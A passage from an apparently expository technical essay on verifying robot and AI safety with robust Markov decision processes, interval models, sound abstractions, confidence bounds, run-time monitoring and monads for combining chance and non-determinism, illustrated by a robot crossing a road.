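Or nature may pick *a new value after seeing where the robot is*. Then all three numbers are free, and one can find the worst case by working backwards. If the robot is in the middle with one move left, it ends there by failing, so nature picks b = 0.6 and the robot stays with probability 0.4. If the robot is still at the kerb, it ends in the middle by succeeding, so nature picks c = 0.9. At the first move, nature would rather keep the robot at the kerb, where the final risk is 0.9, than let it reach the middle, where the risk is 0.4. It therefore picks a = 0.6, and the total is

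0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

The most favourable choices are a = 0.9, b = 0.9 and c = 0.6, which give 0.15. The range is now 0.15 to 0.60, so a robot that met the limit of 0.5 under the first two timings fails it under the third, although the interval hasn't changed.

If a, b and c are plotted as a point in a cube, the first timing allows only the cube's diagonal, the second allows a flat slice through the cube, and the third allows the whole cube. Each timing allows everything the previous one does, so the range can only widen or stay the same. For a much less reliable robot, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, the first two timings no longer give the same range. The probability of ending in the middle is at most 0.5 with a single fixed p, but with separate values nature can pick 0.9 for the first move and 0.1 for the second, which gives 0.82.

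Nature sometimes does just as well when it chooses in advance. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 for each period the system stays where it is. Nature can use the rule "go to the first state", the rule "go to the second state", or any mixture of the two. If it alternates between the two pure rules, the system switches every period and the total reward is 0. Nature can plan this without observing the state, because the transitions are certain and it can work out where the system will be. If it had to keep the same rule or mixture throughout, the system would stay put at least half the time from the second period on. In the robot example, the first move has a random result, so nature can't work out in advance where the robot will be.

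### Robust Markov decision processes and rectangularity

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function, which gives a distribution over next states for each state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the transition function with a set of them, from which nature picks. The interval Markov decision process from the previous section is the special case in which each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard theory to similar results published independently in 2005 by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

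The set is *rectangular* if nature's choice at one state puts no constraint on its choice at another. The stricter form, (s,a)-rectangularity, also requires this for different actions at the same state:

𝒫 = the product, over all pairs (s, a), of the sets 𝒫(s, a),

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the distributions that nature may use after action a in state s. In the weaker form, s-rectangularity, the product runs over states only, so the modeller can still link two actions at the same state.

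Every interval Markov decision process is (s,a)-rectangular, but a model of a robot with a single motor is not, because the robot's success probability at the kerb must equal its success probability in the middle. If the two probabilities are plotted against each other, the admitted pairs form the diagonal of a square. The smallest rectangular set that contains them, which Grand-Clément calls the *rectangular extension*, is the whole square. He proves that if nature chooses after seeing the state, the original set and its extension give exactly the same bounds, since at each state only the values available at that state matter. So a modeller who correctly specifies a single motor still gets the bounds for two unrelated motors if the model lets nature choose after seeing the state.

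Iyengar also distinguished *static* semantics, where nature must repeat its choice whenever the system returns to a state, from *dynamic* semantics, where nature may choose again. He showed that the difference doesn't matter for expected total reward in an (s,a)-rectangular model where neither the agent nor nature uses memory. Nature faces the same problem on each visit to a state, so the same choice remains worst each time.

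The robot's specification breaks this pattern because it has a deadline. At the kerb, nature's best value is 0.6 with two moves left and 0.9 with one move left. If nature must fix one value for the kerb and one for the middle for the whole crossing, its best choice is 0.7 at the kerb and 0.6 in the middle. The probability of ending in the middle is then 0.49, and the robot narrowly meets the specification. For the two semantics to agree, the state must include the number of moves made so far. "At the kerb, no moves made" and "at the kerb, one move made" are then different states, so even a static nature can raise the probability to 0.60. Anyone who relies on Iyengar's result for a task with a deadline should check that the model's state includes this count.

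The agent's expected payoff can also depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one action leads to an outcome worth 50 with probability x and to an outcome worth 100 otherwise, and a second action swaps the two outcomes. The probability x lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same for both actions. If nature sees the action first, it makes the worse outcome 90% likely whichever action the agent takes, so the expected payoff is 55. If nature must choose first, the agent can toss a fair coin between the actions and expect 75, whatever x is. Work on s-rectangular sets assumes that nature can't see the latest action, but Suilen and colleagues note that papers often leave this unstated.

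### Consistency over time as a reason for rectangular sets

Economists arrived at rectangular sets by asking when people who value plans by their lower expectation would stick to a plan. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) require *dynamic consistency*, which says that if two plans are the same today, and tomorrow you will like the first at least as much as the second whatever you learn, then you should like it at least as much today. Bayesians who maximise expected utility satisfy this automatically. Epstein and Schneider prove that someone with a set of distributions satisfies it exactly when the set is rectangular and she updates each member by Bayes' rule.

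A set of distributions is rectangular if recombining its members always gives another member. A recombination uses one member's probabilities for tomorrow's news and, for each possible piece of news, any member's probabilities for what follows it, perhaps a different member each time. In the cube above, this means that a, b and c can be chosen separately.

Ellsberg's urn shows what goes wrong without this property. Suppose that 30 of the 90 balls are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are green. One ticket pays £1 on red or green, and the other pays £1 on blue or green. The lower expectation is £0.50 for the first ticket and £0.67 for the second, so a cautious buyer takes the second. Someone then draws a ball and tells her only whether it is green. If it is, both tickets pay. If it isn't, the probability is at least 0.40 for red and at least 0.33 for blue, so she now prefers the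 first ticket. When she chose the second ticket, she could have foreseen that neither answer would make her prefer it.

Making the set rectangular removes the conflict, but it also makes the probability of red, which is known to be 1/3, range from 0.20 to 0.56. This happens because the enlarged set combines the probability of green from an urn with 15 blue balls with the later probabilities from an urn with 45, and vice versa. The second ticket's lower expectation falls to £0.44, so the buyer prefers the first ticket from the start. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case, but they find it natural where people form their beliefs one step at a time, as with a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in the same interval at every step.

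They also distinguish the set of probability laws that someone thinks possible from the larger set she uses to evaluate plans. The larger set includes the effects of reasoning backwards, so it need not describe what she believes about the urn. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. The original urn set would be rectangular if the buyer first learned whether the ball was red.

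I don't think this argument matters much for a verifier that checks one complete policy before deployment, because the verifier won't revise its preferences partway through. Verifiers mostly use rectangular sets because they make the worst case much easier to compute. As in the buyer's case, though, these sets leave out facts that link different steps. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that rectangular sets can be very conservative when the same underlying factors affect many transitions, and proposes making all the probabilities depend on a small number of shared factors. The quality of the robot's one motor would be such a factor.

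### Three kinds of independence

The literature on *imprecise Markov chains* draws similar distinctions for processes without actions, in which each state has a credal set of distributions for the next state. *Limit Behaviour of Upper and Lower Expected Time Averages* (2020) defines three versions:

- Under *repetition independence*, the set contains only chains that use one transition matrix throughout.
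- Under *complete independence*, the matrix may change from step to step, but each process must still be an ordinary Markov chain, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the time. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, works with the same kind of set under the name *strong independence*.
- Under *epistemic irrelevance*, the set contains every process whose next-step distribution, after any history, lies in the credal set for the current state.

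The last name can mislead, because the history is irrelevant only to which distributions are possible at the next step. The actual distribution may still depend on it. For example, a process in the set might succeed with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.6 after a success. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2019) therefore uses the term "imprecise Markov property". The bounds depend only on the current state, but the individual processes need not be Markov chains.

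These three versions match the three timings only if one also specifies whether the success probability may differ between places. For each combination, the table gives the probability that the robot ends in the middle.

| How the values may vary over time | Same value at the kerb and in the middle | Separate values for the kerb and the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Never (repetition independence) | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.49 |
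| From move to move, fixed in advance (strong independence) | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Freely, depending on the history (epistemic irrelevance) | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

With strong independence and separate values, nature can reach 0.60 without observing the robot, by fixing in advance the second move's probability of success at 0.6 from the middle and 0.9 from the kerb. So even if nothing in the environment reacts to the robot, a modeller has to ask whether conditions can differ between places at the same moment.

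Epistemic irrelevance gives the same range in both columns because its definition refers only to the credal set at the current state, which removes any link between the kerb and the middle. Nature gains nothing here by remembering more than the robot's position and the number of moves, because the specification depends only on where the robot ends up. Extra memory could help nature if, for example, the specification limited how often the robot may stand in the middle during a longer crossing.

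Some sets of trajectory distributions can't be built from a set of starting distributions and a set of transition matrices. Škulj shows that reversing an imprecise Markov chain, as one would to infer where a robot came from, generally produces such a set. He instead uses sets of joint distributions over two successive states, which can express more and are easy to reverse.

### What the convex hull adds

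A credal set is convex by definition, but if a robot's p is the same at every step, its possible trajectory distributions form a curve. Taking the *convex hull* produces a credal set by adding all mixtures of the distributions on the curve.

The two moves are independent in every distribution on the curve, but they are correlated in an equal mixture of the distributions with p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. In this mixture, the first move succeeds with probability 0.75, and both moves succeed with probability (0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.585. If the moves were independent, both would succeed with probability 0.75², or about 0.563. The second move succeeds with probability 0.78 after a success and 0.66 after a failure.

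The bounds on any expectation stay the same, because an average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged. This mixture, for instance, gives a probability of 0.33 for ending in the middle. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to save memory in software. It stores only the extreme points of its sets, since a mixture of other points never changes the lower expectation.

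Taking the hull therefore doesn't weaken a certificate that caps the probability of an accident, but it does affect claims that aren't about expectations. For example, the two moves are independent under every distribution on the curve but not under most distributions in the hull. Taking the hull also removes the distinction between a robot with an unknown fixed p and one picked at random from a mixed batch.

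Mixing fixed values of p can make a success more likely after another success, but never less likely. The distribution that gives 0.60 makes success less likely after a success, so it isn't in the hull of the fixed-p distributions. A modeller who takes this hull has therefore not allowed nature to react to the robot's position.

The order of operations can still change the bounds. Suppose inspectors know that a motor is either good, with p = 0.9, or faulty, with p = 0.1. The robot ends in the middle with probability 0.18 in both cases, and therefore in every mixture of the two. If the modeller takes the hull first, allowing any fixed p from 0.1 to 0.9, she admits p = 0.5, and the upper probability rises to 0.5. To keep it at 0.18, she has to work out the two trajectory distributions first and then take their hull.

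### A worn motor, the weather and a driver

The simplest way to check the timing is to have the verifier output nature's worst choices along with the bound, and to ask whether those choices could happen. The bound of 0.60 is reached only if the robot's moves are weak at first, then strong if it is still at the kerb and weak if it has reached the middle.

Letting nature choose p again at each state makes no sense for a worn motor, whose condition doesn't depend on the road and hardly changes during one crossing, so p should be fixed. If nature can choose again, the verifier rejects robots that are safe for every fixed p, and testing looks useless. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and nature decides which one leads to a reward. If nature decides once, the agent knows the right action after a single try and gets the reward every time from then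 on. If nature can decide again each time, the agent can do no better than toss a coin and get the reward half the time. Over months of use, a motor does wear, and a fixed p becomes too optimistic. The modeller can then include the amount of wear in the state and limit how fast it grows.

Weather changes during operation but doesn't respond to the robot, so a model should give it a separate value for each step, fixed in advance. Each step's value should be the same at the kerb and in the middle of the road if rain affects both alike, but should differ by place if water collects in the middle. If the values can depend on what the robot does, the worst cases will include rain that starts whenever the robot leaves the kerb. If the model uses one value for all steps, it leaves out every crossing during which the weather changes, which understates the risk by 0.32 for the unreliable robot above.

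A driver can watch the robot, wave it off the kerb and then block its way. To model her, nature has to choose after seeing the state, and also after seeing the robot's action if she can observe it before she responds. Choosing the wrong timing is most dangerous here because nothing in the calculation looks odd. The verifier returns 0.48 and the robot passes. The mistake may show up only in the field, for instance if the robot's moves succeed 90% of the time from the kerb and 60% of the time from the middle. Both rates are inside the interval, so checking each against its bounds will miss the problem, and engineers should also compare the rates between positions. A driver who has learned the robot's whole policy, and acts on what it would do in situations that haven't arisen, needs a richer model.

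## Why the worst-case bound is safe to rely on, and when it becomes too loose

The robot at the road has an upper probability of 0.48 or 0.60 of ending in the middle, depending on how much freedom nature has. Either number is useful only if the robot's real risk is no higher. The proof that it is no higher is short, but it relies on a condition that no calculation inside the model can check.

### The proof and its condition

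1. Let p* be the true distribution over trajectories, and suppose that it belongs to the credal set C. The upper probability of harm is the largest value that any member of C gives to harm. The value under p* is one of these, so it can't be larger. For the same reason, it can't be smaller than the lower probability.
2. Enlarging the set can widen these bounds but never narrow them, because the maximum and the minimum then range over every old member and possibly more.
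3. Suppose the world model has several components, such as a motor, a sensor and a driver, each with its own set of behaviours, and that the trajectory set contains everything one choice per component can produce. Now replace one component with an overapproximation. Every old combination is still available, so the new trajectory set contains the old one, and by step 2 the upper probability of harm can only rise. If it is still below the limit, it was below the limit before.

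Because of step 3, engineers can build a model from roughly specified parts. Someone who can't model a driver's attention can write "she brakes at some point in the next three seconds, or not at all". If the proof still holds, it also applies to the real driver.

This only works for claims about every member of the set. A claim that something *can* happen, for example that drivers sometimes give way, may be true in the larger model and false in the smaller one. It also only works when the extra options belong to the environment. If the model gives the robot a move that the real robot can't make, the verifier may certify a policy that the robot can't carry out. A safe model therefore has to include everything the real environment can do, and give the agent only moves it can really make.

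The worst-case bound is guaranteed to hold if C contains the true distribution p*. If the robot's success probability is really 0.55, just outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, the guarantee can fail. With one fixed p, the robot ends in the middle with probability 0.495, which is above the certified 0.48. A true p of 0.95 is also outside the interval, but the risk is then only 0.095, so the certificate still holds. Membership in C is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the certificate holds whenever the true probability of harm is no higher than that of the worst member. Small errors in C also have a limited effect. If p* is within total variation distance d of some member of C, the true probability of harm exceeds the upper probability by at most d.

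### Sound abstraction

The model of the road has three positions, but a real robot can stand anywhere, so "at the kerb" covers infinitely many physical states. A *sound abstraction* is a coarse model that drops such detail without dropping any behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues define it using real states X, a rule f that gives a distribution over the next real state, abstract states A with their own rule g, and a relation a that links each real state to the abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

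(f, then a) ⪯ (a, then g).

On the left, the real system takes a step, and then we describe the result in abstract terms. On the right, we first describe the starting state in abstract terms, and then the abstract model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side can produce.

For models with sets of distributions, *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a soundness condition that is easier to check. Each abstract state s is a region of real states. The abstraction is sound if, for every real state in the region and every action, the true distribution over the next region belongs to the set that the model assigns to s and that action.

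Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.88 from the edge of the kerb and 0.62 from a metre further back. A model that treats both positions as "at the kerb" is sound if it uses the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, but not if it uses the average, 0.75. The robot may also stand in a different spot on each visit to the kerb, and the spot may depend on what happened before. The model must therefore let nature pick a new value from the interval at every visit, even if the motor never changes. The coarse description of the robot's position makes this freedom necessary here, although it looked like an exaggeration in the previous section.

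A guarantee for a sound abstraction also holds for the real system. At each step, nature can pick the member of the set that matches the robot's actual position, and these choices reproduce the real probabilities of every abstract trajectory. The lower bound assumes nature's worst choices, so the real system does at least as well as the bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues reserve level 4 of their scale for world models that have been proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics, and they expect the computation to be immense. Even such a model would also need data. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

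### From a drone in turbulence to an interval model

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao et al., 2023) shows how to build such a model when the equations of motion are known and linear but the distribution of the noise is unknown. The main example is a drone that has to reach a target within 64 time steps without hitting an obstacle. Six numbers describe the drone's state, three for position and three for velocity.

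The model has one state for each of 25,515 regions of the state space, and one more for everywhere outside the grid. Entering that last state counts as failure.

Each action in the model aims at the centre of some region. The model allows the action in a region only if the drone could reach that centre in one step, without noise, from *every* point of the region. This follows the rule about the agent's options, since the drone can make every move in the model, though it may also have moves that the model leaves out. It also means that the drone ends up at the target point plus noise wherever it starts in the region, so its starting position within the region doesn't affect the probabilities.

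To bound the transition probabilities, they collect N samples of the noise, shift them to the target point and count how many land in each region. The counts give an interval for each transition's probability. Their formula amounts to the Clopper–Pearson interval with the error rate divided by another factor of N, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

Software works backwards from the deadline to find the policy with the highest lower bound on success. In flight, the controller looks up the policy's action for the drone's current region and computes the thrust that aims at the target point.

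The procedure stops if the lower bound reaches the required value, here 0.75. It also stops if the upper bound is below 0.75, because more data won't help. Otherwise it doubles the number of samples. Starting from 25 samples, it established the guarantee of 0.75 for the drone at 3,200. For comparison, a Hoeffding interval with a 1% error rate extends 0.33 either way with 25 samples and 0.03 with 3,200.

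Badings and colleagues also built a model with the same states and actions that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. They then simulated both controllers 10,000 times for each sample size. With exact probabilities, the drone succeeded much less often than the model predicted. This is expected, because choosing the policy that looks best favours policies whose success probabilities happen to be overestimated. With intervals, the drone always succeeded at least as often as predicted.

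Two details weaken the drone's certificate. Each interval has an error rate of 1%, and the model has at least 9 million transitions. Many transitions share an interval, but the error rates of the different intervals still add up to far more than 1, so the paper's theorem gives no overall confidence that all the intervals are right. The model also assigns probability zero to any region that no sample reached, although the paper's formula would give an upper bound of about 0.004 with 3,200 samples. The certificate therefore assumes that the noise never leads to a region that the samples missed. The simulations can't show whether real turbulence behaves like this, or whether successive gusts are independent, as the method requires.

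They did calculate the overall confidence for a second example, in which one satellite has to dock with another while avoiding a third. The grid had 158,125 regions, and symmetry reduced the number of different intervals to about 6.4 million. For 95% overall confidence, each interval could have an error rate of at most 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. The lower bound on the probability of success was 0.56, and the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulations.

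### Why more data can fail to help

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the equations of motion are known. Its method needs only records of the system's state, the control input and the resulting state, plus a *Lipschitz constant* L. If two states are a distance d apart and the control input and noise are the same, the resulting states are at most Ld apart.

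Suppose one record starts at x and ends at y. We don't know where another point in the same region would have ended up under that noise, but its endpoint can be no farther from y than L times that point's distance from x. Nazeri and colleagues therefore draw a shape around y large enough to contain the possible endpoints for every starting point in the region. If the whole shape lies inside a target region, the record counts towards both ends of that interval. If only part of the shape does, the record counts towards the upper end only.

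They tested this on a car that has to reach a parking space through a small maze, using a grid of 12 by 12 cells and 200 million records. The first attempt gave a vacuous bound on the probability of success. Dividing each cell into 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 smaller cells to calculate the intervals gave useful bounds from the same number of records. In 100 simulations with the finer grid, the controller was safe and robust.

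Geometry explains most of this. The car's displacement doesn't depend on where it starts, so L is 1. In a square cell of width h, every point is at least 0.71h from some corner, so the shape around y is at least 1.41h across and can't fit inside any cell. The probability interval for moving to any particular cell therefore starts at 0, however many records there are. Dividing each cell 2 by 2 halves the shape's minimum size to 0.71h, which can fit inside a cell of width h. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also attributes zeros at the ends of intervals to this kind of overapproximation.

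A finer grid requires more computation, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by treating each coordinate separately. The method estimates the probabilities of landing in each column and each row and multiplies them, rather than estimating the probability for each cell directly. With ten divisions in each of four dimensions, the model stores 250 times fewer numbers. A shape also has to fit in only one direction at a time. On five test systems, the certified probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with the older method.

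The improvement comes from the extra assumption that separate, independent noise affects each coordinate. The parking car violates this assumption because one steering error moves the car both sideways and forwards. If engineers used the method there, the set might no longer contain the truth, so they could not rely on the tighter bound.

Intervals can also be loose because they treat each outcome separately. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, all the intervals for the next region start at 0, so the interval model allows a distribution that never reaches region 5 or region 6, although the real system reaches one of them at least a fifth of the time. The separate intervals for green and blue in Ellsberg's urn had the same problem. Adding bounds on groups of regions fixes this. Gracia and Lahijanian prefer a model that moves to a group with a fixed probability and then lets nature choose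 within the group. They prove that, for a given partition of states and noise, this model is at least as tight as any model with bounds on groups, and it is also quicker to solve.

Software for this is only beginning to appear. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for learning interval models of unknown systems from data and reports that no general-purpose tool for doing so existed before.

### The price of covering everything at once

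Suppose a world model has 20 unknown success probabilities, and engineers observed 63 successes in 84 trials for each one. Each probability gets its own 95% Hoeffding interval, from 0.602 to 0.898. But a proof that uses all 20 intervals needs every one of them to contain the true probability. If the experiments are independent, the chance of that may be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The *union bound* is the usual correction. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. The sum stays at 0.05 if each of the 20 intervals has an error probability of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The Hoeffding margin becomes √(ln 800 / 168), about 0.199, so each interval now runs from about 0.55 to 0.95.

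For the robot, the upper probability of ending in the middle rises from 0.48 to about 0.495 with one fixed p, and from 0.60 to about 0.67 if nature chooses a new p each time. The engineers would need 153 trials for each probability, instead of 84, to return to the original width.

After that, the intervals widen slowly as their number grows, because the margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. With the satellite's 6.4 million intervals, each corrected Hoeffding interval is only about 2.3 times as wide as a single uncorrected one at 95% confidence. As Nazeri and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, when all the intervals hold together, the guarantee covers every policy at once. Engineers can therefore search for the best policy using the same data, without a further correction.

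Building a full set of intervals may be wasteful if only one finished policy needs to be certified. An alternative is to run the policy many times and put a single interval around its failure rate. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) takes a partly similar approach. It uses an interval model at only 50% confidence to find a controller, and gets its guarantee from a separate statistical argument. On a drone task with at most 200 recorded disturbance trajectories, it puts the probability of completing the mission above 64% with its own method and at 38% with the interval model alone.

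The overall confidence also limits how small a risk anyone can certify. If the intervals are all right with probability 95%, and the certified risk is one in a million, there is still a 5% chance that the certificate rests on a wrong interval. Bringing the total risk near one in a million requires reducing that 5% to the same level. By Hoeffding's inequality, this only doubles the width of a single interval, but the chance that the trials weren't independent or were recorded wrongly is then far larger than the error the formula accounts for.

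### A small chance of error at every step

Confidence intervals deal with unknown numbers inside the model. For events outside it, the modeller can use contamination, which reserves a probability ε for anything at all. If the reserve applies at each of n steps, it produces the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a model that may be wrong.

To see this, take a policy that satisfies the specification with certainty inside the model. At each step, the model's own distribution has weight 1 − ε, and nature controls the remaining ε. Write L(k) for the lower probability of getting through k more steps safely, so that L(0) = 1. Nature's worst choice is to spend the whole ε on an immediate accident, which gives

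L(k) = (1 − ε) L(k − 1) + ε × 0.

After n steps, the bound is L(n) = (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the policy is safe inside the model only with probability q, the bound is q(1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is only about 0.37. To keep it at 0.95 over the same number of steps, ε has to be about 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

In this calculation, ε is the chance that the model fails at the next step *given that it has held so far*. If we know only that the model fails at each particular step in at most one run in a thousand, the failures at different steps could all occur in different runs. Every run of 1,000 steps could then contain a failure, so the guarantee would be zero instead of 0.37.

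The bound also counts every failure of the model as an accident. Most surprises on a road are harmless, but a modeller who wants to tighten the bound for that reason has to justify a number for the harmful share. Some errors also don't recur at every step. If the doubt is whether the engineers measured the width of the road correctly, a single reserve of 0.05 covers the whole run, however long it is.

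### Finding out why a bound is loose

A disappointing bound can mean that the system is dangerous or that the calculation is too cautious. Engineers can often tell which by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of looseness | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | The bound keeps improving as the sample grows | More data |
| Many intervals must hold at once | The bound improves at a lower overall confidence | Fewer separate intervals |
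| Coarse regions | Many intervals start at 0, and more data hardly help | A finer partition |
| Separate intervals for linked outcomes | No real state could produce nature's worst distribution | Bounds on groups of outcomes |
| Nature chooses afresh at every step | Nature's worst choices could not follow one another in reality | A different timing, or more memory in the state |
| A reserve for unmodelled events | The bound decays as the run gets longer | A smaller reserve, or monitoring |

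The algorithm that computes the bound can also make it looser. If none of these changes makes a difference, and nature's worst behaviour could really happen, the bound isn't loose. The modeller then has to learn more about the system or change how the system behaves.

Comparing the satellite's guarantee of 0.56 with its simulated success rate of 0.74 gives the total gap, but not its causes. The comparison also requires a simulator with the true noise, which engineers have for a benchmark but rarely for a real system.

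### When an honest set rules nothing out

The most serious objection to the method is that none of these repairs will help with people or economies. If the set contains everything a driver might do, it includes deliberately driving at the robot, so the upper probability of a collision is 1 whenever a car is near. If the modeller excludes such drivers to get a tighter bound, she is assuming something about people that she can't prove, which the set was supposed to avoid.

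Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the related objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. They reply, in part, that a model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. This is true, but a guarantee that weakens far enough becomes vacuous, and including the uncertainty doesn't prevent that.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to cover every course of events that could lead to harm, while a planner only has to predict the one it aims for. A clever planner can also steer towards situations that are easy to predict. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

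Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and is a good reason to prefer a vacuous bound to a precise number from an arbitrary prior. But a regulator who receives only vacuous bounds will stop asking for them, so the method also needs ways to produce useful bounds.

*Narrower specifications* are the most promising option. Suppose the robot needs 4 seconds to cross and no car on this road exceeds 20 metres per second. If the robot sets off only when the nearest car is more than 80 metres away, and it doesn't stall, no driver can hit it on the road. The proof assumes a maximum speed for cars but nothing about what drivers intend. The remaining risk is that the robot stalls halfway, which the interval for its motor can bound. Similarly, nobody can bound tomorrow's share prices,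 but a trading system that buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than it has invested.

Both specifications cover less than one would like. The robot may wait all day at a busy road, and a driver who mounts the pavement can still hit it. The limit on trading losses doesn't cover the trades' effects on everyone else. Dalrymple accepts a similar restriction for ARIA's programme, whose specifications were to focus on harm that arises from within the system. He also wanted early applications where scientists already understand the phenomenon and small initial differences don't make predictions unreliable. Starting with such applications is sensible for a first demonstration, but it leaves the hardest cases for later.

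Splitting a long run into shorter horizons improves the overall bound only if somebody uses the breaks to check the model, repair the system or stop it. With ε = 0.001, a certificate for 100 steps gives a bound of 0.90, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 steps. But covering 1,000 steps takes ten of the shorter certificates in a row, and their combined bound is (0.999¹⁰⁰)¹⁰, which is again 0.37.

*Run-time monitoring* supplies that check. Dalrymple's plan included software that compares incoming data with the world model, especially the claims the safety proof relies on. It also included a backup policy, which performs the task less well but is safe in more situations. The system switches to the backup when verification of the main policy fails. For the robot, the monitor could measure the speed of every approaching car and keep the robot at the kerb if one exceeds 20 metres per second.

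Suppose that, whenever the model fails, the monitor notices in time and the backup prevents harm with probability at least 0.95. The chance of an accident per step falls from 0.001 to 0.00005, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.95. But the 0.95 assumed for the monitor and backup also needs evidence, and it has to hold for events that nobody thought to put in the model.

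Monitors are also much better at checking limits than probabilities. One measurement is enough to show that a car is going too fast. But if the robot's success probability has dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, the monitor needs to observe a few hundred moves to distinguish the two values with 5% error rates, and the robot may have an accident long before that.

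## Combining component models that contain both chance and non-determinism

The model for the robot at the road is small enough for a person to check all of it by hand, but a model of a power grid during an epidemic is much larger. Dalrymple uses the grid and the epidemic to explain why ARIA's programme wanted models that fit together. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine project changes the course of the epidemic, but few people know both subjects. Nobody could write one big model directly either, since 20 components with 10 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. So separate teams have to write the components, and software has to combine them.

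Component models are difficult to combine when each contains both chance and non-determinism. The most obvious method is mathematically impossible, and the usual substitute can give different answers depending on which of two unrelated components is listed first.

### Monads

A *monad* is a rule for chaining steps whose results are uncertain. Its *unit* turns a definite value into a trivially uncertain one, such as "the kerb, with probability 1". Its *multiplication* flattens uncertainty about uncertainty into a single layer, so that the uncertain result of one step can feed into the next. The rule must satisfy two laws. A trivial step must change nothing, and a chain of three steps must give the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The second law lets a team combine its own components and hand over the result.

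The *distribution monad* handles chance. Its unit assigns probability 1 to a given value, and its multiplication multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for paths that end in the same place. This is how two independent moves, each with a success probability of 0.75, gave the robot a 0.375 probability of ending in the middle of the road.

The *powerset monad* handles non-determinism. Its unit turns a value into the set containing only that value, and its multiplication takes the union of all the reachable sets. After one move the robot may be at the kerb or in the middle, and after two it may be in any of the three positions.

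Dalrymple wants a single framework for both chance and non-determinism. That framework would be one monad, so that any component can be chained with any other by the same rule, whatever mixture of the two each contains.

### Why the two monads do not combine directly

The natural plan is to let each step return a set of distributions and to build the chaining rule out of the two existing ones. Computer scientists do this with a *distributive law*, which here would turn any distribution over sets into a set of distributions. The law must satisfy several conditions, and three of them already conflict:

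- If the set {a, b} is certain, the result contains exactly "certainly a" and "certainly b".
- If every set has one member, nothing is left to choose. A fair coin between {a} and {c} gives only the distribution with half its weight on a and half on c.
- Relabelling the outcomes before applying the law gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards.

Now consider a fair coin toss. On heads the outcome is a or b, and on tails it is c or d, with no probabilities assigned within either pair. Suppose a distributive law existed, and let R be the set of distributions it returns for this example.

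1. Relabel c as a, and d as b. The set is now {a, b} however the coin lands, so only "certainly a" and "certainly b" may remain. Before the relabelling, every distribution in R must therefore have put all its weight on {a, c} or all of it on {b, d}.
2. Relabel d as a, and c as b, instead. By the same reasoning, every distribution in R puts all its weight on {a, d} or all of it on {b, c}.
3. These two facts together leave every distribution in R with all its weight on a single outcome.
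4. Finally, relabel b as a, and d as c. The coin now decides between {a} and {c}, so the result must be half a and half c. But relabelling can't split the weight of a distribution that has it all on one outcome.

So no such law exists. The proof is usually credited to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, including by Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel, who reported it in their work.

The usual repair is to require the sets of distributions to be convex. If {a, b} has probability 1, the result then contains every mixture of a and b, as well as certainty of a and certainty of b, and step 1 no longer forces all the weight onto {a, c} or {b, d}. For finitely many outcomes, these convex sets are the credal sets introduced earlier, restricted to those with finitely many corners.

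*Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) gives the chaining rule for these sets. If a distribution from the first step puts weight pᵢ on outcome i, and the next step maps i to the credal set Sᵢ, then choosing one distribution φᵢ from each Sᵢ gives the average Σ pᵢφᵢ. The new credal set consists of the averages from every possible choice of the φᵢ, for every distribution that the first step allows.

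The robot's probability of ending in the middle then ranges from 0.15 to 0.60, because under the chaining rule nature chooses after seeing where the robot is.

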